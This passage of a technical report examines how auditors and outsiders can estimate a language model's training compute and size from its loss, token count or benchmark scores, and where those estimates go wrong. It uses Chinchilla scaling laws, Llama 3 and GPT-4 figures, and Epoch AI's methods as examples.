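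An auditor who knows N, as in the zkLLMPoT scheme, only has to solve for D. Knowing N removes the ambiguity along the curve but doesn't make the answer less sensitive to errors. With N fixed, the relative error in D is the error in loss divided by the product of b and the data term. At the compute-optimal point, this equals the figure from the formula above. It is larger for a small model trained for a long time, whose data term is tiny, and smaller for a large model trained briefly. For example, given a loss of 1.937 and the fact that Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, an auditor would get 1.4 trillion tokens from the printed constants and 9.1 trillion from the refit.

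### Laws stretched beyond their data

The runs behind both fits were small by current standards. When Hoffmann and colleagues held compute fixed and varied model size, their largest budget was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took more than 10,000 times as much, so anyone who inverts the loss of a model like that is using the formula far outside the range where it was tested.

*Ambiguous Fits* measures how much freedom this leaves. It took four published sets of scaling runs, fitted the formula to each in the standard way, and then searched for other constants that fit the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, with the ratio held at 20 tokens per parameter, the equally good fits disagreed about the compute needed for a given loss by factors of between 14 and 146. These factors apply directly to an outsider estimating compute from a loss.

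Part of the spread comes from poor fitting. The standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the best achievable, depending on the set. Better fitting would not eliminate the spread, though. On an artificial dataset, two sets of constants with fitting errors within 1% of the best possible still gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of about 75. These factors compare the most extreme fits rather than typical ones, but the search for extremes on the real data was not exhaustive, so the full range there is at least as wide as the one found.

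One of the four sets came from Marin, whose own forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss. The two results are compatible because the data from the small runs allowed many curves, and Marin's choices led to a good one. If a developer's scaling law is accurate to 0.2%, the error in the compute estimate at a loss of 1.937 would be only 10 to 18%. But an outsider doesn't know in advance which of the curves that fit equally well is right for someone else's model.

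The shape of the formula may also be wrong. In Hoffmann's Chinchilla formula, the benefit of more data does not depend on model size. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law that couples the two by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a further power. When both laws were fitted to an L-shaped subset of one large collection of runs, the Chinchilla formula's prediction error was 2.5 inside the fitted range and 9.8 far outside it, while the coupled law's was 0.8 and 1.6. When they were fitted to the full collection, the coupled law was still better close to the data but hardly better far from it (2.3 against 2.5). Coupling would also change how sensitive the estimate is to errors in the loss, because the multiplier 1/a + 1/b has to be divided by the extra power. If that power is below one, small errors matter even more.

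### Why one developer's loss doesn't fit another's law

So far, the loss has come from the same kind of model, data and tokenizer that were used to fit the scaling law. In practice, an outsider would combine DeepMind's 2022 constants with a loss from a developer whose setup is undisclosed, and nearly every difference between the two setups changes the estimate.

**Test text.** Hoffmann's L is a smoothed training loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues treat as equivalent to a test loss because their runs saw less text than the corpus contains. E therefore describes how predictable DeepMind's training mixture is. That mixture was 45% web pages, 30% books, 20% news and C4 (a public web corpus) combined, and a little code and Wikipedia. They repeated some experiments on C4 and on code, and again found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The rule for splitting compute between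 the two therefore seems to carry over to other kinds of text, but this comparison doesn't supply a new E. An E taken from one kind of text can't be used for another, because Chinchilla's losses on code and mathematics were far apart.

*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava et al., 2026) fits a single law to 26,300 losses from 64 model configurations trained on up to 200 languages. All languages share twelve of the law's constants, but each also needs three of its own: an irreducible loss and a scale for each of the two terms. By analogy, an auditor who picks a new test text needs at least three new constants before applying the law. The auditor could estimate them by running open models of known size and token count on that text, but this works only so far as the open models resemble the hidden one in other ways.

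**Tokenizer.** A larger vocabulary splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) fits a curve for the number of tokens per character at each vocabulary size, which can be used to calculate the size of this effect. The curve gives 0.253 tokens per character for a vocabulary of 32,000 (Meta's Llama 2 7B) and 0.228 for 256,000 (Google's Gemma-7B).

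If two models with these vocabularies gave the same passage the same overall probability, the one with the larger vocabulary would have an 11% higher loss per token, for example about 2.15 instead of 1.937. With the printed constants, a loss of 2.15 gives a compute estimate 57 times smaller, even though both models predict the text equally well.

There are two common corrections. Bits per character divides the total loss on a text by the number of characters instead of tokens. The unigram-normalised loss compares the probability the model gives each token with that token's frequency in the corpus, which measures how much context improves the model's predictions. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* uses the unigram-normalised loss and finds that it correlates strongly with bits per character. Dag and colleagues also use the unigram-normalised loss.

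Bits per character is much easier to get from a verified loss than the unigram version. The auditor can divide the summed loss from the zkLLMPoT proof by the number of characters in the chosen text, without knowing anything about the tokenizer. The unigram version requires the frequency of every token, which the developer would have to supply. Either way, the auditor also needs a scaling law in the same unit, but Hoffmann's constants are in nats per token for DeepMind's tokenizer.

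**Training data and recipe.** Cleaner data should let a model reach a given loss with fewer tokens, in which case a law fitted to poorer data would overstate the compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* cites evidence from DeepSeek that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower with higher-quality data. Repeated data has the opposite effect. An estimate that ignored repetition would be closer to the amount of unique text than to D, and so would understate the compute. Dag and colleagues count the first pass over a text in full and give later passes less and less weight. In a test on a larger model that had gone over the scarcer languages many times, this adjustment cut the prediction error from 0.32 to 0.17.

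The training recipe matters even when the data and formula stay the same. *Ambiguous Fits* lists other causes that researchers have found for disagreements between published scaling laws, including how teams counted FLOP, how long they warmed up the learning rate, and whether they tuned their settings separately for each model size.

**Mixture-of-experts design.** A developer can add experts to a model without adding much compute. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) ran over 280 experiments with up to 2.7 billion active parameters and fitted a law that predicts loss from active parameters, tokens and the number of experts. In their law, the number of experts changes the scale and exponent of both the active-parameter term and the token term, but not the irreducible loss, which is a property of the text.

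For a fixed compute budget, they find that more experts always give a lower loss if the developer adjusts the rest of the design. So estimating a mixture-of-experts model's compute from its loss with a dense law gives too high a figure. The best design also has fewer active parameters and trains on more tokens as the number of experts grows. At 10²² FLOP, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 88.6 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 136.9 billion tokens.

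The dense figures also illustrate how poorly scaling laws transfer between teams. They come to under 5 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommend about 20 (10 billion parameters and 205 billion tokens) for an only slightly larger budget of 1.23 × 10²² FLOP. Even with the exact compute, an outsider would estimate a model nearly twice as large from one team's law as from the other's.

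Researchers disagree about how the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models changes with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it shrinks as models grow, but note that those experiments kept the number of training tokens fixed, which could hide some of the benefit. Ludziejewski and colleagues increased tokens along with compute, and their fits show the advantage growing with model size. The direction of this trend determines whether a scaling law fitted to dense models becomes more or less accurate for mixture-of-experts models at the frontier.

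If using a mixture of experts changed only the constants A and B, the sensitivity formula would keep its multiplier, and the estimate would be off by a correction that an outsider might be able to calibrate. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives conditions under which this is mostly true. But *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) argues that a dense law isn't sufficient, because details such as the number of experts active at once and the share of experts that every token uses interact, and their effects on the loss aren't always monotonic. Its own law has five factors, so an outsider who has only the final loss would already need to know most of the architecture to use it.

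If the number of experts is known, however, the law in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* reduces to Hoffmann's formula with different constants, so the same inversion works. But these laws can extrapolate poorly. Dag and colleagues refitted several of them to their own runs, which had at most 590 million active parameters, then tested them on a model with 1.15 billion active and 21 billion total parameters. Hoffmann's formula was off by about 0.23 nats and Ludziejewski's by about 0.25. For the billion-parameter example run, whose reducible loss is 0.89, an error of 0.23 would make the compute estimate wrong by a factor of four to seven. The test model had only twice as many active parameters as the largest model in the fit, though it had also trained on more than twice as many tokens and in 200 languages.

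**Longer training.** Developers often train small models far past the least-compute point because small models are cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, against a least-compute figure of about 150 billion. In such cases, the estimate of C is only a lower bound.

### Estimating GPT-4's size in 2023

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its parameter count or training compute, people used scaling laws to guess its size. They worked from compute rather than from a loss, so their guesses test only part of the method, the assumption that the developer trained a dense model at the size that reaches a given loss with the least compute.

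Shortly before the release, one forecaster on an online forum assumed that OpenAI had used between 2,000 and 15,000 Nvidia A100 chips for one to six months. This gave a median of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with the middle half of outcomes between 3.2 and 9.7 × 10²⁴. The forecaster then looked up the best model size for that budget in an average of the three tables from Hoffmann and colleagues, one for each of their methods, and got between 175 and 280 billion parameters, with a best guess of about 200 billion.

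That lookup used what seems to be a misprint in the third of those tables, which lists 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a 175-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion tokens. The formula 6ND gives 1.26 × 10²⁵, and the same table lists more than 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a 67-billion-parameter model. Correcting the value raises the forecaster's average for 175 billion parameters from 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median budget then corresponds to a model of about 160 billion parameters.

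A second forum estimate, from 2023, started from Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4's training compute and gave about 400 billion parameters, with a range from 100 billion to 1 trillion. (At 20 tokens per parameter, 400 billion parameters corresponds to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.) The upper limit was based on a statement by Hoffmann and colleagues that a trillion-parameter model would be the best choice only with a budget of about 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4 was therefore probably smaller than a trillion parameters, unless Epoch AI's figure was about ten times too low or OpenAI had found better scaling laws.

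Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, reported that GPT-4 had more than 1 trillion parameters and was sparse, as mixture-of-experts models are. They cited many unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not confirmed the report. They also argued that a dense model of that size would be too slow, because it has to read every parameter from memory for each token it writes. By their calculation, even eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips couldn't do that fast enough to keep up with a person reading along, yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 on older A100s for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens.

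If the report is right, both estimates were too low as counts of total parameters. The best guess of 200 billion was too low by at least a factor of five, and the true figure was above the wider range. The compute guess in the first forecast may also have been too low. Patel and Wong write that OpenAI wanted to scale up a hundredfold from GPT-3. If this referred to compute, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the top of the forecast's middle range.

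The second estimate looks much better as a guess about active parameters. A sparse model with more than a trillion total parameters could easily have a few hundred billion active ones, well within the range of 100 billion to 1 trillion. But nobody can check the estimate without a confirmed active count, and a tenfold range would be easy to get right. The forecaster's two caveats covered errors in the compute figure and the scaling law, but not the possibility that the model was sparse.

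## Estimating size and compute from a token count

A token count D alone doesn't determine a model's size or quality. To estimate size from it, an outsider has to guess how many training tokens the developer used per parameter. The usual guess is 20, which fits Chinchilla but gives sizes ten to several hundred times too large for many recent small models. A token count is far more informative when combined with a compute total or a loss.

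### The rule of 20 tokens per parameter

The rule goes back to a table in which Hoffmann and colleagues list the cheapest training run for models of 400 million to 10 trillion parameters. By that table, a 400-million-parameter model needs 8 billion tokens and a 175-billion one needs 3.7 trillion. The ratio stays between 20 and 22.4 for every size listed. An outsider who knows only D can then take two steps:

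1. Divide by 20 to get the size, N = D/20.
2. Put that size into 6ND to get the compute, C = 0.3 × D².

Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens give estimates of 70 billion parameters and 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and both are correct. This is a weak test because Hoffmann's team used the same analysis to choose Chinchilla's size. If a developer used a different ratio of tokens to parameters, the estimates of N and C are both wrong by the same factor. For a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter, both estimates would be ten times too high.

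*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter as an empirical calibration to real runs, since it doesn't follow cleanly from the fitted constants. The refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* supports 20 for runs of Chinchilla's size, but it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 at 10²⁶ FLOP and above. So even if an outsider knew that a developer wanted the lowest loss for its compute, a count of 15.6 trillion tokens could mean anywhere from 390 billion to 3.9 trillion parameters.

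### Three Llama models, one answer

Meta's Llama 3 models are a good test of the rule of 20 tokens per parameter because Meta published their sizes and token counts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes dense models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Meta trained the two smaller ones on about 15 trillion tokens each and the largest on 15.6 trillion. The rule gives 750 billion parameters for each of the smaller models and 780 billion for the largest. These estimates are too high by factors of 94, 11 and 1.9, respectively.

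The compute estimates are off by the same factors. For the 8-billion model, the rule gives 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while 6ND with the true size gives 7.2 × 10²³.

Even the 405-billion-parameter model, which Meta meant to be about compute-optimal, has 39 tokens per parameter. Meta fitted its own scaling law to runs of up to 10²² FLOP and extrapolated it to a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, a ratio of 41. Meta also found that the loss changes less around the best split between parameters and tokens as compute grows, so a developer can move some way from the optimum with little increase in loss.

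Meta's law wouldn't have helped an outsider much. It gives the best number of tokens for C FLOP of training compute as 0.29 × C^0.53, with both constants rounded. Solving it for 15.6 trillion tokens gives about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 860 billion parameters, which is slightly worse than the estimate from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Meta presumably used more decimal places than it printed.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter underestimates the size of older models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind used the same number for Gopher. The rule gives 15 billion parameters for both, but GPT-3 has 12 times that many and Gopher has 19 times. For Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, the estimate is 39 times too small. Meta already used the same token count for different sizes in its first LLaMA models. *LLaMA* (2023)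 reports 1.4 trillion tokens for both the 33- and 65-billion-parameter models. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on the same number.

### Why developers overtrain small models

Training a model far beyond 20 tokens per parameter wastes training compute, but the developer also pays every time someone uses the model. The usual estimate is 2N FLOP for each token that a model reads or writes in use, against 6N for each token in training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the two costs and look for the cheapest model that reaches a given loss:

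total compute = 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens in use)

A smaller N lowers both terms, while the extra training tokens needed to make up for it raise only the first. The best model size therefore shrinks as expected use grows. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime. Total compute is lowest with a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data. Training takes about 29% more compute, but the total, including inference, falls by 28%.

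This is a problem for anyone who estimates model size from the token count D. When the developer in the example switches to the cheaper design, the token count nearly triples and the size falls by more than half. Both changes would increase the rule of 20's overestimate of size, together by a factor of about six.

The ratio of tokens to parameters seems to have no natural ceiling that an outsider could use as a limit. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, and trained the smallest on 10,000 tokens per parameter. Its loss was still falling at that point, although each further improvement needed exponentially more text.

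The open models of 2025 and 2026 in the next table all have ratios far above 20. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), and those for Mula come from *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026). *EMO* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model of the same name. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small dense model for mathematics.

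| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Size by the rule of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 3.3 billion | 30.5 billion | 36 trillion | 10,900 | 1.8 trillion |
| Mula-7B-A1B (2026) | 1.3 billion | 6.9 billion | 4 trillion | 3,100 | 200 billion |
| EMO (2026) | 1 billion | 14 billion | 1.05 trillion | 1,050 | 53 billion |
| Limite 1B (2026) | 1.04 billion | 1.04 billion | 236 billion | 230 | 12 billion |

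The Qwen3 ratio assumes that this model was trained on all 36 trillion tokens, a figure Alibaba gave for Qwen3 in general. The sample is also only four models, all of them small, and developers have the most reason to overtrain small models.

Some research runs still use about 20 tokens per parameter. Marin's 25-billion-parameter run on 600 billion tokens has a ratio of 24, and the test models in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) get about 20 tokens per active parameter. An outsider who knew that a run was a scaling experiment could use the rule with some confidence. For released products, the cases above range from 0.5 to nearly 11,000 tokens per parameter, so the token count D alone hardly limits the parameter count N.

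### Adding a compute total

If an inspector releases the compute total C along with the token count D, an outsider can calculate the parameter count N as C/(6D) without guessing the ratio of tokens to parameters. Meta's published figures for the largest Llama 3 model give 406 billion parameters, and the true count is 405 billion. The calculation works equally well for an overtrained model because it doesn't depend on why the developer chose that ratio.

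If C is 10% too high, the estimate of N will also be 10% too high. This matters most when the compute total comes from chip time. Meta reports that the 405-billion-parameter run attained 38 to 43% of its chips' peak speed, depending on the configuration. An outsider who had only the chip-hours and used the 30 to 50% range that Epoch AI's *Estimation* treats as typical would get sizes from about 300 to 500 billion parameters. That is still much closer than the rule of 20, which gives 780 billion.

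### Adding a loss

A loss can stand in for the compute total if the outsider has a suitable scaling law. Solving the formula from the previous section for N, with D known, gives

N = (A / (L − E − B/Dᵇ))^(1/a)

With the printed constants, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and predicted loss of 1.937 give an estimate of 70 billion parameters. The estimate falls to about 50 billion if the loss is 0.01 too high and rises to about 102 billion if it is 0.01 too low. An error of half a percent in the loss therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5.

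Choosing the wrong constants does more damage. With the refit from *Chinchilla Scaling*, the same two numbers give about 400 billion parameters.

The method can still distinguish models that the token count can't. With the printed constants, the formula predicts losses of 1.949, 1.858 and 1.819 for the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. Meta's actual losses would differ, because it used different text and a different tokenizer from DeepMind. The 8-billion model's size is the easiest to estimate, because its size term is large. An error of 0.01 in the loss changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.8 to 2.1 for the 405-billion model.

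The formula is also least reliable for heavily overtrained models. Sardana and colleagues found that a law fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overstates the benefit of extra tokens at extreme ratios. An outsider using such a law would subtract too small a data term, attribute the rest of the loss to the model's size and estimate too few parameters. The fitted constants also changed a lot. The irreducible loss was 0.17 when fitted only to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, and 1.45 when fitted to all the runs. Even with all the runs, the formula didn't fit the 150-million-parameter model well.

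### What counts as a token

These estimates assume that D is the number of tokens the model processed, counted with the developer's tokenizer, over the same stretch of training as the compute or the loss. Published counts often violate at least one of these assumptions.

Dividing C by 6D gives a mixture-of-experts model's active parameters but not its total. In the smallest group of test models in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, eleven designs have about 82 million active parameters and train on 1.6 billion tokens, but their total parameters range from 82 million to 765 million. The same N, D and C could therefore describe models that differ ninefold in the number of parameters the developer has to store.

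The size of a dataset can be larger or smaller than D. Mula was trained on one pass through its 4-trillion-token dataset, while the earlier OLMoE was trained on 1.3 passes through the same data. Limite's developers built a corpus of 346 billion tokens but used only 236 billion of them. Dividing Limite's pretraining compute by six times the corpus size would give a parameter count about a third too low.

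Repeating training data also distorts the estimate from loss. Dag and colleagues discount repeated tokens by an amount that depends on the total number of stored parameters, which is one of the unknowns. According to the subtitle of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data. Overfitting raises the loss on held-out text, so an outsider who ignored it would again estimate too few parameters.

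**Synthetic data.** Training on text written by another model takes the same 6N FLOPs per token as training on any other text, so dividing C by 6D still gives the model's size. The 6ND figure excludes the compute used to generate the text. Synthetic text is more of a problem for the loss method, since constants fitted to ordinary text may not hold for it. At least a third of Limite's corpus is machine-written. Synthetic textbooks, lecture notes and similar material make up 19% of the tokens. Web pages make up 35%, of which about 40% are synthetic rewrites, and the remaining 46% are partly synthetic questions and answers.

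**Tokenizers.** On a sample of English text, Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token and Llama 2's averages 3.17, so the same text is 24% longer in Llama 2's tokens. Under the rule of 20, that difference would change the estimate of N by 24% and the estimate of C, which depends on the square of D, by about 55%. A count in the developer's own tokens needs no correction when combined with a compute total. An inspector who counts with a different tokenizer, or knows only the number of characters, has to convert the count, and the conversion rate may be different for code or other languages.

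### Which stages a count covers

Technical reports differ most in what they count as the start and end of training. The 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3 405B cover only the standard pretraining stage, in which the model processed up to about 8,000 tokens at a time. Meta then extended this to 128,000 in a further stage. The count for EMO in the table above combines a trillion tokens of pretraining with 50 billion from a final phase in which the learning rate fell to zero. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists six stages for one model: pretraining, mid-training, long-context extension, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. An unlabelled token count for such a model could cover training up to the end of any of these stages.

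To compare Limite's training compute with that of other models, Prignano and colleagues used a figure of 1.71 × 10²¹ FLOP. This covers pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and a stage in which the model learned from a large set of ready-made solutions, but not reinforcement learning. Dividing it by six times the 236 billion pretraining tokens gives 1.21 billion parameters, which is 16% too many because the token count covers only pretraining.

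The other models in their comparison were harder to estimate. For MiniCPM5 2B, they had only the count of one trillion tokens for mid-training, the stage between the main pretraining run and fine-tuning, so their estimate omits the main run. For the Qwen3.5 models, they assumed the 36 trillion tokens reported for Qwen3. They warn that the training stages counted differ from model to model.

The same problem affects anyone who collects such figures in bulk. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, searched papers and other public information for the size and pretraining tokens of 77 open models, and calculated 6ND wherever they found both. Each result depends on what the developer chose to include in the reported figures.

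Reinforcement learning also makes the conversion from tokens to compute unreliable, because the model writes its own practice answers and then trains on them. By the figures above, a token that it writes and trains on once takes about 8N FLOP, with 2N to write it and 6N to train on it. A token that it writes but never trains on takes only 2N. If a token count combines these with pretraining tokens, dividing C by 6D gives the wrong size, and an outsider can't correct it without knowing how many tokens of each kind there were.

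## Estimating training compute from benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are the easiest values for an outsider to get. Developers publish them at launch, anyone with paid access can measure them again, and several verification schemes would certify them. A score can't separate parameters from training tokens, so it gives at best an estimate of training compute. Among models of known compute, scores rise with compute, and Epoch AI uses this trend to estimate missing values in its database. The trend gave tolerable estimates for models up to about 2024. Reinforcement learning has since raised scores with little extra compute, so estimates from scores can now rank two models' training compute in the wrong order.

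### Epoch AI's procedure

Epoch AI turns to benchmark scores when information about a model's architecture, data, hardware and training time is scarce. Its documentation describes roughly these steps:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for many models, including models of known compute such as Llama 3, Mistral Large and Nemotron 4.
2. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to the scores as a function of training compute.
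3. For a model of unknown compute, find the point on each curve that matches its score and read off the compute.
4. Cross-validate by leaving out some of the scores and checking that the estimates stay reasonable.
5. Combine the result with any other evidence about the chips the developer had.

Fitting the curves only to models that turn compute into performance about as efficiently as the unknown one can also help. To estimate training compute for the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI used only models at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Older models needed more compute for the same score, so including them would have pushed the estimates up.

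The result is imputed compute, the amount that the models in the fit would have needed to reach the score. The developer may have used a different amount.

The inversion itself is short. Let x be the logarithm (base 10) of training compute and s the score as a fraction. The simplest sigmoid is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where m is the value of x at which models score 50% and k sets how steep the curve is. Solving for x gives

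x = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s))

An error Δs in the score shifts x by about Δs / (k × s × (1 − s)). This shift is smallest at a score of 50% and grows towards either end. If the curve climbs 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute at its midpoint, a one-point error changes the compute estimate by 21% at a score of 50% and by a factor of 2.7 at 95%.

### A worked inversion on GPQA Diamond

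GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that most models below 10²⁴ FLOP struggle to beat guessing, and that scores above that level rise by about 12 points with every tenfold increase in compute. Assuming that the line starts from 25% at 10²⁴ FLOP, the inversion is

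C ≈ 10²⁴ × 10^((score − 25)/12)

Two models of known compute can test the formula. Meta's model card for Llama 3.3 lists scores of about 49% for Llama 3.1 405B and 48% for Llama 3.1 70B. The formula gives 10²⁶ FLOP for the larger model, 2.6 times the true 3.8 × 10²⁵. For the smaller model it gives 8.3 × 10²⁵, 13 times the 6.3 × 10²⁴ implied by its size and token count. The larger model used six times as much compute but scored only about one point higher.

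Some of the error in the estimate is due to chance. On 198 questions, the score of a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of about 3.6 points, enough to change the estimate by a factor of two. The rest is probably due to differences in efficiency, since Denain's trend includes older models, and he notes that newer ones such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outperform older models with the same compute. Using only models of similar efficiency, as Epoch AI does, would correct part of this error.

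Scores on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute. A steeper curve gives a sharper estimate if the noise is the same, but Denain found this trend much noisier than the one on GPQA Diamond. Averaging over dozens of benchmarks cancels errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. It does not correct for an unusually good training recipe, which raises all the scores together and makes the average overstate compute as much as any single score does.

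Hardware evidence often gives a better estimate of training compute than benchmark scores do. Suppose the scores imply 10²⁶ FLOP to within a factor of 10, and reports about the developer's cluster imply 3 × 10²⁵ to within a factor of 3. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse square of its error on that scale. The result is 3.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP to within a factor of 2.7, which is hardly better than the cluster estimate alone.

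### Confidence classes and circular evidence

Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three confidence classes, defined as 90% intervals.

| Class | True value within a factor of | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reported the figure, or only the fraction of peak chip speed had to be assumed |
| Likely | 10 | An important detail, such as the arithmetic precision, is missing |
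| Speculative | 31 | Training time and hardware are themselves guesses |

The class reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is most uncertain. Epoch AI classes GPT-4 as Speculative because it estimated the model's training time and hardware from second-hand reports. Speculative estimates have an uncertainty of a factor of 31 in either direction, a range of almost three orders of magnitude. For example, a Speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP is compatible with anything from 3 × 10²³, far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, to 3 × 10²⁶, above California's threshold of 10²⁶.

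Epoch AI excludes imputed compute figures from any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute, and a field in the database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out. Including them would be circular, because a model with imputed compute lies on or near the fitted curve by construction and so makes the curve look better supported than it is.

Imputing training compute from benchmark scores would harm studies of efficiency the most. If a developer reaches a given score with a tenth of the usual compute, imputation assigns the model the usual amount and the improvement disappears from the data. For the same reason, an auditor can't use compute inferred from a verified score as evidence of how efficiently the developer trained the model.

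### Research on scores and compute

Epoch AI's procedure uses sigmoid curves because of a study by its researcher David Owen, *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). The study covers five orders of magnitude of compute, according to Epoch AI's *All articles*. Owen predicted scores at ten times the compute of the models he fitted. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, the average error was 6 percentage points for the aggregate score and 18 points for individual tasks. An 18-point error on a curve like GPQA Diamond's would make the compute estimate wrong by a factor of about 30, so the method depends on aggregating many tasks.

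Within one family of models, training compute can predict benchmark scores well enough for planning. Epoch AI cites forecasts of GPT-4's coding performance and of Llama 3's score on the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Ruan and colleagues, who also collected the sizes and token counts of 77 open models, studied differences between families. They fitted "observational scaling laws" to about 100 existing public models, without training new ones. Three underlying dimensions explained about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores, and families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. An outsider who knows the compute of one model in a family could therefore adjust the curve for the family's other models, as long as the developer hasn't changed the training recipe.

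*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) examined why accuracy follows scale less closely than loss does, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. To calculate accuracy, an evaluator takes the probability the model gives to the correct answer, compares it with the probabilities of the other options, and records only whether the correct one came out highest. Each step weakened the correlation with compute. Whether a model gets a question right depends on how probability moves among the wrong answers as well as on the right one, and that movement is hard to predict.

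A more recent approach is to fit the best scores instead of typical ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the upper edge of benchmark scores at each level of pretraining compute, using 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones. The goal was to tell developers what accuracy they could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and current post-training. Inverting this curve gives roughly the least pretraining compute needed to reach a score with good current practice. This minimum would be safer to infer than a developer's actual compute, though a developer with better post-training than the models in the sample could reach the score with less.

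### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models are rarely all tested on the same benchmarks, and each benchmark is informative over only a limited range of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses both problems by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players. Each model has a single capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the predicted score as

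score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as before. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88% and one four units above scores 98%. The statistical fit finds the set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces all the recorded scores together.

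The paper covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Index scores are themselves uncertain. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

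The index replaces dozens of curves with one, but it doesn't correct for differences in efficiency between models from different periods. Ho and colleagues combined it with compute data and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a curve fitted to models a year older than the target would overstate the target's compute about sixfold.

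They also acknowledge that one number oversimplifies what a model can do, that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that a model's result depends on how evaluators run it. A verified score would not solve these problems. A proof can show that a model answered 88% of the questions correctly, but estimating compute from that score still relies on a curve fitted to other developers' models.

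### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 (February 2025), as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues. That would make it the only model in the GPT series to have used less than its immediate predecessor. But GPT-5 scored higher on the index, by about as much as the frontier typically advances in a year, according to Ho and colleagues. Inverting a curve of score against compute would therefore have led to the conclusion that GPT-5 took more compute.

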